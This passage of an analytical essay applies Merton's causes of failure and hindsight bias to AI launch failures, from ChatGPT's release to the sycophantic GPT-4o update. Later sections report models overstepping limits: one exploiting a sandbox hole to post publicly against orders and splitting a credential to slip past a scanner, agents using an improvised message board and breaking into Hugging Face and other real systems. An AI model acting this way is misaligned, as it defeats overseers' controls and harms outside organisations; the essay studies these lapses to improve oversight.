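In the first experiment, students in Israel read passages of about 150 words on unfamiliar events, such as a war between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some students were not told the result. Others read an extra sentence saying that one of the four outcomes had really happened, and Fischhoff varied which one. In all 24 comparisons, students told that an outcome had happened gave it a higher average probability than students told no result. The average difference was 10.8 percentage points. In one group, for example,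 the average estimate for a British victory was 33.8 per cent among students told no result and 57.2 per cent among those told that the British had won.

The supposed outcome also changed which facts seemed important. The passage included the detail that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who believed the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78 on average on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.11 among those who believed the Gurkhas had won.

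Some of this may be reasonable, because an outcome can teach people something about the situation that produced it. Fischhoff's other two experiments largely avoid that objection. In the second, he told 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the result, and their estimates were still 9.2 points too high on average. In the third, 94 students guessed what probabilities uninformed students would give. Those who had been told a supposed result guessed 8.7 points higher for that result than those who had been told none. The third task resembles judging what a lab's leaders could have foreseen.

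Witnesses can also misremember their own past beliefs. Before Richard Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and a colleague asked people to estimate the chances of various events, such as a meeting with Mao. Weeks or months later, when participants believed an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they actually had. An honest former employee may similarly remember a vague worry as a clear prediction.

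Attempts to repeat the second experiment have had mixed results. In *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias* (2021), Chen, Kwan and colleagues found the bias among 890 participants, with an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider moderate. In *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues reported no significant difference among 431 participants in Brazil, and an exploratory analysis of all their comparisons put the effect at only 0.12. The size of the bias in Fischhoff's original task is therefore uncertain. Evidence from beyond that task is stronger, and Fischhoff's review, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), describes the bias in a wide variety of experimental and real-world settings.

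According to the review, warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct how things looked at the time might. To do this for a lab's decision, an investigator can read the documents in date order, including warnings about dangers that never materialised. If a chief executive read forty warnings before a launch and one came true, that one was much less conspicuous then than it is now. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter likewise observed that the signals before the attack on Pearl Harbor became clear only once everyone knew what they had signalled.

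### Selection bias

Uneventful releases get little attention compared with failures, which attract journalists and lawsuits. Anyone who studies only the failures can badly overestimate how much a suspected cause matters.

Suppose 10 of 100 hurried releases fail, and 8 of 100 unhurried ones. Even if hurrying accounts for the whole difference, about eight of the ten hurried failures would have happened anyway. With only 100 releases in each group, a gap of two percentage points could also easily be chance. A reader who hears only about the 18 failures finds that 10 of them, or 56 per cent, were hurried, and may wrongly conclude that hurrying causes most failures.

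Hurrying looks even more like the cause of failures if most releases are hurried. Suppose 900 releases are hurried and 100 are not, and 10 per cent of each group fail. Then 90 of the 100 failures follow a hurried release, even though hurrying makes no difference.

The remedy is to compare failures with similar releases that went well, ideally at the same lab. If the lab cut testing just as short before five launches that caused no trouble, short testing alone is a poor explanation for the failure of the sixth, though it may have raised the risk each time. Outsiders often find this comparison hard to make, because courts seldom order a company to hand over internal messages about a launch that harmed nobody.

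## Ignorance and what a lab cannot know before release

In Merton's sense, ignorance causes a failed release only if the knowledge the lab needed was not available to it. It is not enough that the people responsible would have acted differently had they known what was coming, since that is true of almost any failed release. Whether ignorance caused a failure therefore depends heavily on what counts as available.

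### Missing knowledge and chance

Merton objected to the complaint that people could have foreseen a result "if we had known enough". "Enough" here means enough to foresee the result, so the complaint is a tautology and doesn't explain why anyone missed it. Someone who blames ignorance for a bad launch therefore has to name the missing fact and show that the lab could not reasonably have had it. Saying "We did not know the model would do that" only restates the surprise, while "Nobody had yet run a model like this for longer than an hour" identifies something missing that an investigator can check.

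Merton used the term "chance consequences" for results too complex to predict. He cited the mathematician Henri Poincaré, who had pointed out that tiny differences at the start of a process can produce enormous ones at the end. Whether a new product becomes a craze is probably a chance consequence, since a company could study its customers for a year and still not know which screenshot a million people will share.

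Looking for knowledge takes time. Merton, drawing on the economist Frank Knight, remarked that an economy of social engineers, all busy predicting, would be no more workable than an economy of laundrymen.

It seems reasonable to say that a fact was available to a lab if somebody there already knew it, or if finding it out would have been worth the effort. If an engineer knew about a flaw and nobody consulted that engineer, the lab was not ignorant of the flaw, even though the chief executive was. If nobody thought to ask a fairly obvious question that would have been easy to answer, the cause is closer to error, since Merton counted simple neglect of part of the situation as a form of error.

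### When another week of testing pays

Suppose a lab thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that its new model has a serious flaw, which would cost $100 million if it reached the public. Another week of tests would catch 60 per cent of such flaws, and the delay would cost $2 million. If the lab can cheaply fix whatever it finds, the week is worth this much on average:

saving = chance of a flaw × share the tests catch × cost of the flaw = 0.05 × 0.60 × $100 million = $3 million

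The tests save $1 million more than they cost, on average. If the chance of a flaw is only 2 per cent, the same tests save an average of $1.2 million, which is less than they cost, and the lab does better to release the model without them. The tests break even when the chance of a flaw is about 3.3 per cent.

Testing also has to stop at some point. If the first week finds nothing, the chance that a flaw is present falls from 5 per cent to about 2 per cent, because the tests would probably have caught one. A second week that caught 60 per cent of what the first missed would save only about $1.2 million. Even that estimate is optimistic, since flaws that survive one round of tests are likely to be the kind those tests are bad at finding.

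A lab does not know how likely a new model is to have a serious flaw. If one of its 20 earlier releases was seriously flawed, it might put the chance at 5 per cent, but with so few releases the true rate could be well under 1 per cent or more than 20. The new model may also be unlike all the earlier ones. A manager who wants to launch can argue for 2 per cent and a cautious colleague for 5, and the lab cannot rule out either figure from its record.

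The other inputs are uncertain too. For a danger that nobody has thought of, the share of flaws that the tests catch may be close to zero, and ten more weeks of the same tests would then achieve as little as one. The cost of a flaw depends on whose losses are counted. If half of the $100 million falls on outsiders whom the company never compensates, the week of tests saves the company only $1.5 million, so it has a financial reason to skip tests that would be worthwhile for society.

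### The launches of ChatGPT and Bing's chatbot

OpenAI expected little of ChatGPT when it released it on 30 November 2022. The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024) reports that the company worried it would be a dud, partly because it could not do arithmetic. The software developer Simon Willison (2023) quoted an article from The Atlantic in which an employee described a betting pool on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000. OpenAI's president announced that ChatGPT had reached a million users within five days.

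Probably no one at OpenAI could have known that figure in advance. For *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Heaven (2023) interviewed four people who had worked on the chatbot. One of them, Jan Leike, pointed out that the same basic models had been available to software developers for almost a year. OpenAI welcomed ChatGPT's popularity, but three months after the launch Leike still could not say why it had spread so fast. If its makers could not explain the craze after seeing it, they could hardly have predicted it.

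The chatbot's flaws were much less of a surprise. In its launch announcement, OpenAI (2022) warned that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers, complied with harmful requests and showed bias. Staff and outside groups had tried to break the model, and trusted users had been given early access. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, told Heaven that the only unwanted outputs these tests found were ones the older GPT-3.5 also produced. The team also knew that users could jailbreak the model, meaning trick it into ignoring its restrictions. The jailbreaks that followed the launch were a kind of harm the company had foreseen and accepted.

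The team apparently did not ask whether safeguards good enough for a small audience would be good enough for millions. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Heaven that ChatGPT seemed ready because limited evaluations had found it somewhat more factual and safer than models already in use. That comparison concerns the harm in a typical conversation, but the total harm also depends on the number of conversations. A chatbot that gives half as many dangerous answers per user as its predecessor, but has a hundred times as many users, gives fifty times as many dangerous answers overall. Agarwal said that problems the company already knew about had become critical because of ChatGPT's popularity.

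A rough range for ChatGPT's possible number of users, from a few thousand to many millions, would have been enough to show that the high end needed a plan. But according to the Atlantic article that Willison quoted, many employees who were not directly involved, including some in safety roles, did not realise that ChatGPT had launched. Schulman also admitted that he had underestimated how much people would probe ChatGPT's politics, and thought that better choices in collecting training data might have reduced the problem. A few testers with strong and differing political views could probably have shown this in advance.

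Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine in February 2023, using a newer OpenAI model that it had customised for search. False statements caused trouble almost immediately. Agarwal told Heaven that a single factual mistake became a big issue for Microsoft and Google because their products were supposed to be search engines. Ignorance does not explain this trouble, because fabrication had been the ChatGPT team's biggest concern before ChatGPT's own launch.

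Within days of the Bing chatbot's release, users published long conversations in which it had insulted them or declared its love. Microsoft explained that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model, and soon limited each session to five. It also said it had not fully envisioned people using the chatbot for entertainment. Microsoft could not have known exactly what users would type, but a tester can ask 15 questions in an afternoon, and two months of public ChatGPT use had already shown that people like to play with chatbots and provoke them. Microsoft seems not to have asked how the chatbot would behave in long conversations. If its testers did see the problem, the company misjudged it or accepted it.

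### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT for most users the same day. Many were upset. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes, whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. By the Sunday after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring the model back.

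In *The head of ChatGPT on AI attachment, ads, and what's next*, Heath interviewed Nick Turley, who ran the product, in the week after the launch. Turley denied that OpenAI had removed the model to save money. He said users had consistently told the company that choosing between models was confusing, so it wanted to choose for them. OpenAI had kept the old models for subscribers paying $200 a month, thinking they were the users who cared. Turley said the mistake was not realising how many users on other plans cared too. He said the strength of people's feelings about one model's personality was also a surprise.

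OpenAI knew before the launch that users could become attached to ChatGPT. Altman wrote afterward that the company had been closely tracking this attachment for about a year, and Turley confirmed it. In April, OpenAI had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter people too much, so it had recent evidence that users noticed changes in a model's manner. But Turley had not expected people to be attached to GPT-4o in particular rather than to ChatGPT as a whole.

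Even if nobody can measure how much people will miss something until it is gone, OpenAI could have narrowed this gap in knowledge by taking GPT-4o away from a few users first. ChatGPT had 700 million users a week, so a trial on one in a thousand would have covered 700,000 people. OpenAI could also have given notice, as it already did before retiring models that developers and business customers relied on. Keeping an old model running costs money for computing power, but far less than delaying a launch, so even a modest chance of a backlash would have justified the precaution. OpenAI seems mostly to have failed to ask how much users would miss the model.

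But a trial would have had to measure the right thing. Turley told Heath that growth after the launch looked good, but warned that usage figures might not show how the most committed users felt. A company that tracked only logins might have run the trial and concluded that nobody minded.

### The model that kept trying

In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described failures that the company's existing tests had not captured. The failures involved an unreleased model that could work on its own for very long periods and had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim in geometry. OpenAI had given some staff monitored access to the model.

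In one case, OpenAI had the model work on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to report its results only on Slack, its internal messaging service, but the model instead followed the contest's instructions to post them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The sandbox was supposed to prevent this, but the model searched for about an hour, found a weakness and posted its entry. Earlier models had given up when the sandbox blocked them.

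In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked it after detecting a login credential in its code. The model then split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them while the program ran, so the scanner never received it whole. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it did this to get around the scanner. OpenAI's safeguards evaluated actions one at a time, and each step could look acceptable on its own.

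OpenAI could not have written a test for the specific hole in its sandbox because it did not know the hole existed. But even without knowing where the weak points were, it could have tested how a model built for persistence reacts when blocked, by giving it long tasks with deliberate obstacles in a more tightly sealed environment. The GitHub episode happened during an internal evaluation, which suggests that long tests can expose this behaviour before staff start relying on a model.

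OpenAI concluded that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour. This is true, but it comes close to the tautology Merton complained about, since it would excuse any omission. A better defence is that earlier models had stopped when they met a barrier, so the company had little reason from experience to expect anything else. That makes ignorance a larger part of this case than of the GPT-4o withdrawal. But the company had deliberately built a model that was more persistent than its predecessors, and it still relied on tests designed for models that ran for shorter periods.

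### Outside testers and studies of users

Involving more people makes it more likely that someone will ask a question the lab's staff have missed. Outside testers are useful because they don't share the staff's assumptions, and they can work at the same time as the lab's own team. In the earlier example, the lab's testing catches 60 per cent of flaws, which reduces the chance of a remaining flaw from 5 per cent to 2 per cent. If outsiders working in the same week catch 60 per cent of the remainder, they save another $1.2 million on average without further delay, so they are worth hiring for any fee below that.

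The benefit shrinks if the outsiders look in the same places as the staff. OpenAI used outside testers before launching ChatGPT, but the model's politics still surprised Schulman. Testers whom a company asks to break a model may never consider what happens if ten million people like it.

Studies of how people use a model, such as interviews, surveys and small trials, can reveal some of what testers miss. Turley's advice to spend time where the most committed users talk is an informal version of this. Designers can also try to imagine a product's effects before it exists. Do and colleagues describe decks of cards that prompt designers to consider effects on society, and design fiction, in which people invent a future world containing the product and think through what goes wrong there. They caution that developers of these methods have often assumed the methods work, and that their effect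 is hard to evaluate. The cards might have prompted someone to wonder about a user whose closest confidant is GPT-4o, but OpenAI could not have learned from them how many such users it had.

### Staged release and what only use can show

Some flaws are too rare for any reasonable number of testers to find. Suppose a model does serious harm to one user in 10,000. A hundred testers have only about a 1 per cent chance of including anyone it affects. With 10,000 users the chance rises to 63 per cent, and with 30,000 to 95 per cent. If the company releases the model to 30,000 people first, the flaw will harm about three of them, and the company will probably learn of it if it is monitoring for harm. Releasing the model to 700 million people at once would harm about 70,000.

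This is the case for staged release, in which a lab gives a model to a few people, watches what happens, and widens access only if nothing serious goes wrong. OpenAI released GPT-2 this way in 2019, and it now separates use by its own staff from release to customers. It has also used the phrase "iterative deployment" more loosely, applying it in 2022 to ChatGPT, which anybody could sign up for on the first day. The iterations in that case were successive models, each building on lessons from the last, and they did not limit how many people were exposed to a new model's flaws at once.

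The long-running model is the best evidence here that releasing in stages helps. Because few people had access, OpenAI could suspend it, turn the failures into new tests, train the model to remember its instructions over longer tasks, and add a monitor that reviews a whole sequence of actions and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. Several weeks after restoring limited access, OpenAI had seen no serious circumvention.

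This is encouraging but thin evidence. The replays used situations that the engineers had just designed safeguards for, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour. OpenAI was also assessing a policy it already favoured. The small scale did not contain every effect either. OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub entry, but other contestants had already seen it and used its method in a series of record-breaking submissions. That method was a harmless improvement in training small models, but a stolen password or a recipe for a weapon would have been just as impossible to take back.

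Staged release also works poorly when the first users differ from the later ones. Software developers had used ChatGPT's underlying models for months, but their use did not show what the general public would do with a chatbot. Some effects take too long to appear during a staged release. People do not grow attached to a model in a two-week trial, so a cautious launch of GPT-4o would probably not have shown how they would react to losing it more than a year later.

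A lab can apply the same idea to training by learning from small models before it builds a large one. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, announced that the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run would stay on hold while the company trained and tested at smaller scale. As in the earlier calculation, the lab accepted delay in return for knowledge. This works to the extent that small runs resemble large ones, and unexpected abilities are a reason to doubt that they always do.

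Learning from an incident has a similar limit. OpenAI strengthened the security of its tests after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the upgrades were insufficient and that agents had escaped a sandbox again. By then OpenAI knew about the general danger and could claim ignorance only of the particular escape route.

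## Error and the warnings a lab misreads

A lab that has the facts it needs can still misread them. Merton says people can err in judging the present, inferring the future, choosing an action or executing it. A ferry captain deciding whether to sail, for example, may misread the barometer. He may read it correctly but expect the storm to pass to the north. He may expect the storm to hit and sail anyway because he weighs the danger badly. Or he may rightly stay in port but tie up the boat with a bad knot. A better barometer would not prevent that last error, so a lab that wants to avoid repeating an error has to know at which step it happened.

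Merton traced errors both to the habit of repeating what worked before and to ignoring part of the situation. People may overlook that part through carelessness or refuse to think about it. He connected the refusal with wishful thinking, in which people's desires distort their view of the facts.

Wishful thinking is easy to confuse with immediate interest, because both involve a strong desire. If a captain wants to get home so badly that he convinces himself the storm will miss him, he has made an error about the weather. If he is so eager to get home that he never thinks about the weather, the cause is immediate interest.

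### The normalisation of deviance

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the American sociologist Diane Vaughan described the normalisation of deviance, a process that looks like error from outside but works differently. She studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on a cold morning in January 1986, when the rubber seals in a booster rocket failed and seven astronauts died. Engineers had found damaged seals after earlier flights, although the design allowed for no damage. They investigated, found reasons to think the seals still had a margin of safety, and recorded the risk as acceptable. After that, damaged seals no longer alarmed them, because they had seen damage before and the shuttle had returned safely.

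In Vaughan's account, managers followed the rules and did not knowingly break them to keep to a schedule, but their idea of an acceptable risk had shifted one reasonable-looking step at a time. This differs from error, where someone who has overlooked a bad reading will usually agree that it is bad once a colleague points it out. A group that has normalised a warning has already looked at it and can explain why it is fine. Normalisation also takes time, so one misjudged launch is not enough to show it. An investigator should look for a series of similar warnings that the group reviewed and accepted.

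The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters argued against flying in such cold weather. They could not quantify their concern, and Vaughan found that NASA's engineering culture gave little weight to unquantified concerns. OpenAI's staff had a similar difficulty in 2025 with concerns about how a chatbot behaved.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, explains how this happened.

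The problem began in training, where engineers have the model answer prompts, rate its answers using several reward signals, and adjust it to make highly rated answers more likely. For this update, they added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

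Each change had looked beneficial on its own. The engineers erred in inferring the future, because they expected the changes to help together as well. Habit probably contributed, since OpenAI routinely tested many small adjustments independently and then combined them into an update.

The combined model's scores were generally good on offline evaluations, which put a model through fixed sets of questions. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it. OpenAI had compared several candidates this way, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), whose New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Users preferred the answers of a candidate that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

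OpenAI misjudged the present situation when it took these results as reassurance. A test of what users like cannot rule out flattery, because users like flattery. Suppose that 10 of every 100 candidate updates flatter people too much, and that users like 9 of those 10 but only 45 of the other 90. Then 9 of the 54 updates that users like are too flattering, which is about 17 per cent, compared with 10 per cent of all candidates. In this invented example, a good A/B result is a mild warning that an update is too flattering.

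None of the tests OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI neglected part of the situation, which is again an error in judging the present. Ignorance is a poor explanation, because the danger was well known. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that a researcher had identified it in 2021 and that Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022. OpenAI had itself published a rule against sycophancy in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The company was already researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but had not made that work part of its release process.

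Before a launch, OpenAI's experts spend time talking to the model, which staff call a "vibe check", and some of them thought the new version felt slightly off. OpenAI and some of its employees disagree about how specific this warning was. According to OpenAI, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and some testers were more worried about the model's tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy problem.

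Both accounts could be literally true if the Slack discussion was not part of the formal testing. The difference matters because managers can easily misread a vague unease, but they have most of what they need to foresee the result once a team names the problem. The employees were anonymous, but there were three of them, and the company had a reason to describe the warning as vague, so it seems more likely than not that some staff had named the problem. The Slack messages would settle the matter because they would be dated.

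By its own account, OpenAI then had to choose whether to launch an update that had done well in its tests or withhold it because of testers' subjective impressions. It launched the update and later said this was the wrong call. Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, a blog post named after OpenAI's review, thought the biggest mistake was trusting the automated evaluations and A/B tests over the vibe checks.

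The choice looks poor even without hindsight. As a third option, OpenAI could have waited a few days while the testers worked out what was bothering them. The company expected the update to be so subtle that it did not plan to announce it, so a short delay would probably have done little harm.

Errors in execution played a smaller part. Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025). A system message gives the model standing instructions before the user's first words. OpenAI changed the message late on Sunday 27 April to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

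Sam Altman wrote that the last couple of updates had made the model too sycophantic, and those included the late March version that OpenAI was restoring. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not go back further because it did not want to lose that version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. If so, OpenAI accepted the flattery that remained after the rollback, and error explains only the worse flattery of the four days before it.

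The case also fits Vaughan's idea of normalisation, but only loosely. Staff who had grown used to the flattering March version may have found the April candidate only slightly worse. But neither OpenAI's review nor the Times investigation shows that anyone examined the March version's flattery and declared it acceptable before the launch.

### Whether growth explains the launch as well

OpenAI had a commercial reason to believe its good results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that by April 2025, the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for the product team. A company spokesperson told them that OpenAI tracks this rate because it shows that people find ChatGPT useful enough to come back to.

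That is often true, but OpenAI had evidence that heavy use could also be a bad sign. In autumn 2024 it had worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on a month-long study of 981 people who used ChatGPT daily. On average, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes. The study does not show that heavy use harmed them, since lonely or unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more. Even so, the finding makes a rising return rate ambiguous, and OpenAI's review of the April launch does not discuss this.

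The but-for test helps to weigh growth against error. If OpenAI had cared nothing for growth but run the same tests, it would still have seen good scores and happy users, and it might well have launched. If it had wanted growth just as much but had run a sycophancy test and got a terrible result, launching would have meant releasing a model that plainly violated its own published rules. Its quick rollback suggests that it would have hesitated, although it acted only after users had complained loudly. The evidence for error is therefore stronger. Interest in growth probably contributed by making OpenAI more inclined to trust the favourable numbers over its testers, which is close to what Merton meant by wishful thinking.

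Some former staff would put more weight on acceptance. Gretchen Krueger, who had worked on policy research at OpenAI, told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks, and that some of the harm to users "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen." She and her colleagues had debated the dangers of AI companionship years earlier, when the companion app Replika was using OpenAI's technology. Her account is good evidence that people at the company had foreseen this general kind of harm, but much weaker evidence about the decision to approve the April 2025 update, because it does not show that those who made it were thinking of the earlier debate.

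### Models that reached real systems during tests

In 2026, models being tested at several organisations broke into outsiders' computer systems. Before a release, testers check how well a model can carry out cyberattacks so that the lab can decide which safeguards it needs. They often turn off the usual safeguards to see the model's full ability, which makes them depend on the test's isolation from the outside world. OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) have each published an account of what went wrong. Meta has also disclosed that its models hacked real systems during testing (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026).

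At OpenAI, the warnings began about six weeks before the most serious attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent, a model that works through a long task on its own, communicating with other agents on an improvised message board. The team also saw agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert that staff traced to the message board, and the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

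In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the affected service, and the evaluations resumed. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the leaders handling that response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered. Within days, agents had broken into Hugging Face, where they ran their own code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

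Ignorance explains part of this, because the agents used software flaws that nobody at OpenAI had known about. But some employees did know in May that the agents were communicating and getting online. If the staff thought this activity was harmless, the decision of 27 June was an error in judging the present. If they saw the danger but thought it didn't justify stopping, they chose to accept the risk. Which it was depends on their reasons. In July, the security team dealt with an outage and a set of known weaknesses, and the company concluded too readily that testing could safely continue.

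OpenAI also had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It used them on many of its largest training runs and on most of its staff's coding agents, but not on these evaluations. The company estimated that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face's systems. The monitors it had at the time might have done worse, because OpenAI improved them after studying what the agents did. Even so, the omission looks like neglect, because the company had a suitable tool and did not use it on the tests that most encouraged a model to attack something.

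OpenAI wrote in its technical report, which Axios quotes, that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", but in the summary it published the same day it wrote that they should have. Only the second wording admits a mistake, since a signal that could have triggered a response may still have been hard to read at the time. The admission deserves some weight because a company under investigation has reasons to avoid making one, even though hindsight bias encourages the stronger wording.

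These events only partly resemble the Challenger case. The engineers Vaughan studied knew about the earlier damage and had an argument for tolerating it. At OpenAI, the main problem was that nobody put the warnings together. Different people saw different warnings, and those who led the July response did not know what their colleagues had seen in May.

Anthropic's case involved a mistaken assumption about how a partner had set up a test. After OpenAI disclosed its incident on 21 July, Anthropic searched the records of its own cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the connection was live, and neither Anthropic nor Irregular, the company that had built the tests, knew. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity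 evaluations* (2026) attributes the open connection to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Setting up the test wrongly was an error of execution, and failing to check it was an error in judging the present situation. Anthropic acknowledged that checking internet access beforehand and watching the tests as they ran would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It later wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

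In April the company had begun to strengthen its defences across the whole company, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. The effort overlooked evaluations, especially those that other companies ran. Merton's idea of neglect fits this case well, because an organisation can examine most of a situation thoroughly and still leave out the part where the trouble starts.

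AISI's error came from habit. It had deliberately given agents internet access to measure what a capable attacker could do. In 10 of 122 test runs, agents took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, including an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced."

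The unauthorised actions took place between 25 and 28 July, after OpenAI's public disclosure. AISI may have thought the news did not apply to its tests, because OpenAI's agents had escaped from a closed environment and AISI had left its environment open on purpose. AISI ended all the runs within an hour once its general security monitoring raised an alarm.

Commercial pressure may have contributed to the failures at OpenAI and Anthropic, but AISI's case shows that an organisation with no product to sell can also keep trusting an old judgement for too long.

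Anthropic's treatment of its models' behaviour is the most plausible case of normalisation. Its staff had already seen milder forms of recklessness, in which a model keeps pursuing a task even when that could cause harm, and had described them in the reports that accompany new models. In September, Anthropic wrote that the incidents had changed its view of how severe the consequences of such known problems could be. NASA likewise kept flying after its engineers had documented a defect. The comparison is incomplete because Anthropic's staff could have documented the behaviour without becoming comfortable with it, and the company was also trying to train it out of its models.

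### The right to block a launch

In its review of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and A/B tests looked good. If the company had followed this rule in April, the testers' unease might have been enough to block the update.

A rule like this also delays good updates. Suppose again that 10 of 100 candidates are too flattering, and that testers object to 8 of those 10 and to 18 of the other 90. If every objection blocks a launch, the company stops 8 bad updates and delays 18 good ones. The rule is worthwhile if releasing a bad update does more than 2.25 times as much harm as delaying a good one. That is probably true of a minor update with no deadline. For a major launch, each delay does more harm, and managers may stop listening to testers whose objections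 are wrong more often than right.

Little direct evidence shows that blocking rights prevent failures at AI labs. The decision of 27 June 2026 suggests that they help only if staff see a reason to use them, since OpenAI's on-call staff considered stopping the evaluation and saw no need to. Under OpenAI's newer rule, staff pause a run after a severe alarm unless they can quickly show that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, whereas the engineers who opposed the Challenger launch felt that they had to prove the flight was unsafe.

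Anthropic found a related problem in training. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated monitors' warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promises of May 2025

OpenAI made several promises after the rollback, and the evidence on whether it kept them is uneven. It seems to have kept the promise to test for sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was already working on such tests and decided to speed up the work. The GPT-5 system card, published with the model in August 2025, included results from a sycophancy test. Outside researchers also found that GPT-5 handled simulated mental health crises better than GPT-4o had. But their findings are about the product, and a company can improve a product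 without changing how it approves launches.

OpenAI's promise to let qualitative concerns block a launch is much harder to check. If OpenAI blocked an update over such concerns, outsiders would not know unless the company announced it. In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone independent to verify them.

OpenAI also promised to communicate proactively about changes to its models, even subtle ones. Its abrupt withdrawal of GPT-4o three months later went against the spirit of this promise. OpenAI said it would let volunteers try models early only in "some cases", so that promise is too vague to check.

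The incentives that had favoured the April update remained. In October 2025, according to four employees, Nick Turley told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the new, safer ChatGPT was not connecting with users. He linked to goals that included raising daily users by 5 per cent by the end of the year. This suggests that anyone trying to block a launch would have faced strong resistance, though it does not show that OpenAI broke its promise about blocking launches.

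### Imagining failure in advance

A premortem is a meeting where people about to approve a plan imagine that it has already failed, and each writes down why. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the method. It puts the tendency behind hindsight bias to good use, since people find it easier to explain a failure they treat as certain than to list things that might go wrong. It also lets doubters speak without seeming disloyal, because the leader has asked everyone for reasons.

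The experimental evidence for premortems is modest. In 1989, Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave longer explanations for an event when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as possible. In 2010, Veinott, Klein and Wiggins had 178 people evaluate a plan for a flu epidemic. Those who did a premortem lost more confidence in the plan than those who used other methods, such as listing its pros and cons. Neither experiment measured whether people then made better decisions, and losing confidence is an improvement only if they were overconfident.

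A premortem would probably have helped most with the GPT-4o update. If the team had imagined withdrawing it within a week, someone who had been discussing sycophancy on Slack could easily have said why. At Anthropic, staff who imagined a model attacking a real company might have asked whether the test machines were really offline. A premortem would probably have helped less with OpenAI's unknown software flaws, because the staff could have imagined an escape without learning how it would happen. Even so, imagining one might have persuaded them to turn on the monitors.

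### Published incident reviews

Published reviews have the best direct evidence behind them. Anthropic began searching its records on 23 July because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face incident. It stopped its cybersecurity evaluations that day and had found all three cases by the next. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed the intrusions. Without OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic might have kept running the same faulty tests for months.

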